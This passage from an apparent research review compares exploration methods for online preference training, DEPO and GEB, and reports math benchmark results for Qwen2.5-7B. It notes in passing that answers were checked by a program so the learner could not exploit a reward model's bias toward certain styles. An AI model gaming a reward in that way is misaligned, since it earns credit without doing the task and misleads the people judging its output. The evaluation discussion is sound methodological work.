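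Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently improves on strong baselines. In the theory, the exploration bonus shrinks as comparisons accumulate and the learner becomes more certain. The implementation divides each pair's uncertainty by the median for past pairs, so the bonus can still distinguish familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones, but its typical size stays the same throughout training. The uncertainty term also barely changes the training signal, so an improvement over online DPO may have other causes.

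### Problems the initial model rarely solves

Chat prompts may be a poor test of exploration, because the initial model often already gives acceptable answers. Li and colleagues therefore tested exploration on math problems with Qwen2.5-7B. They removed about 5,000 problems that the model could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. A program checked the answers and labeled them, so the learner couldn't gain by exploiting a reward model's bias toward certain styles. The score is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

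| Test | DPO | Three versions of GEB |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, and they occur where exploration should, in theory, matter most. The AIME gain is about two more solved problems out of 30, so the OlympiadBench gain is stronger evidence. The score also favors exploration, because a model can score well by producing varied attempts even if its typical answer is wrong.
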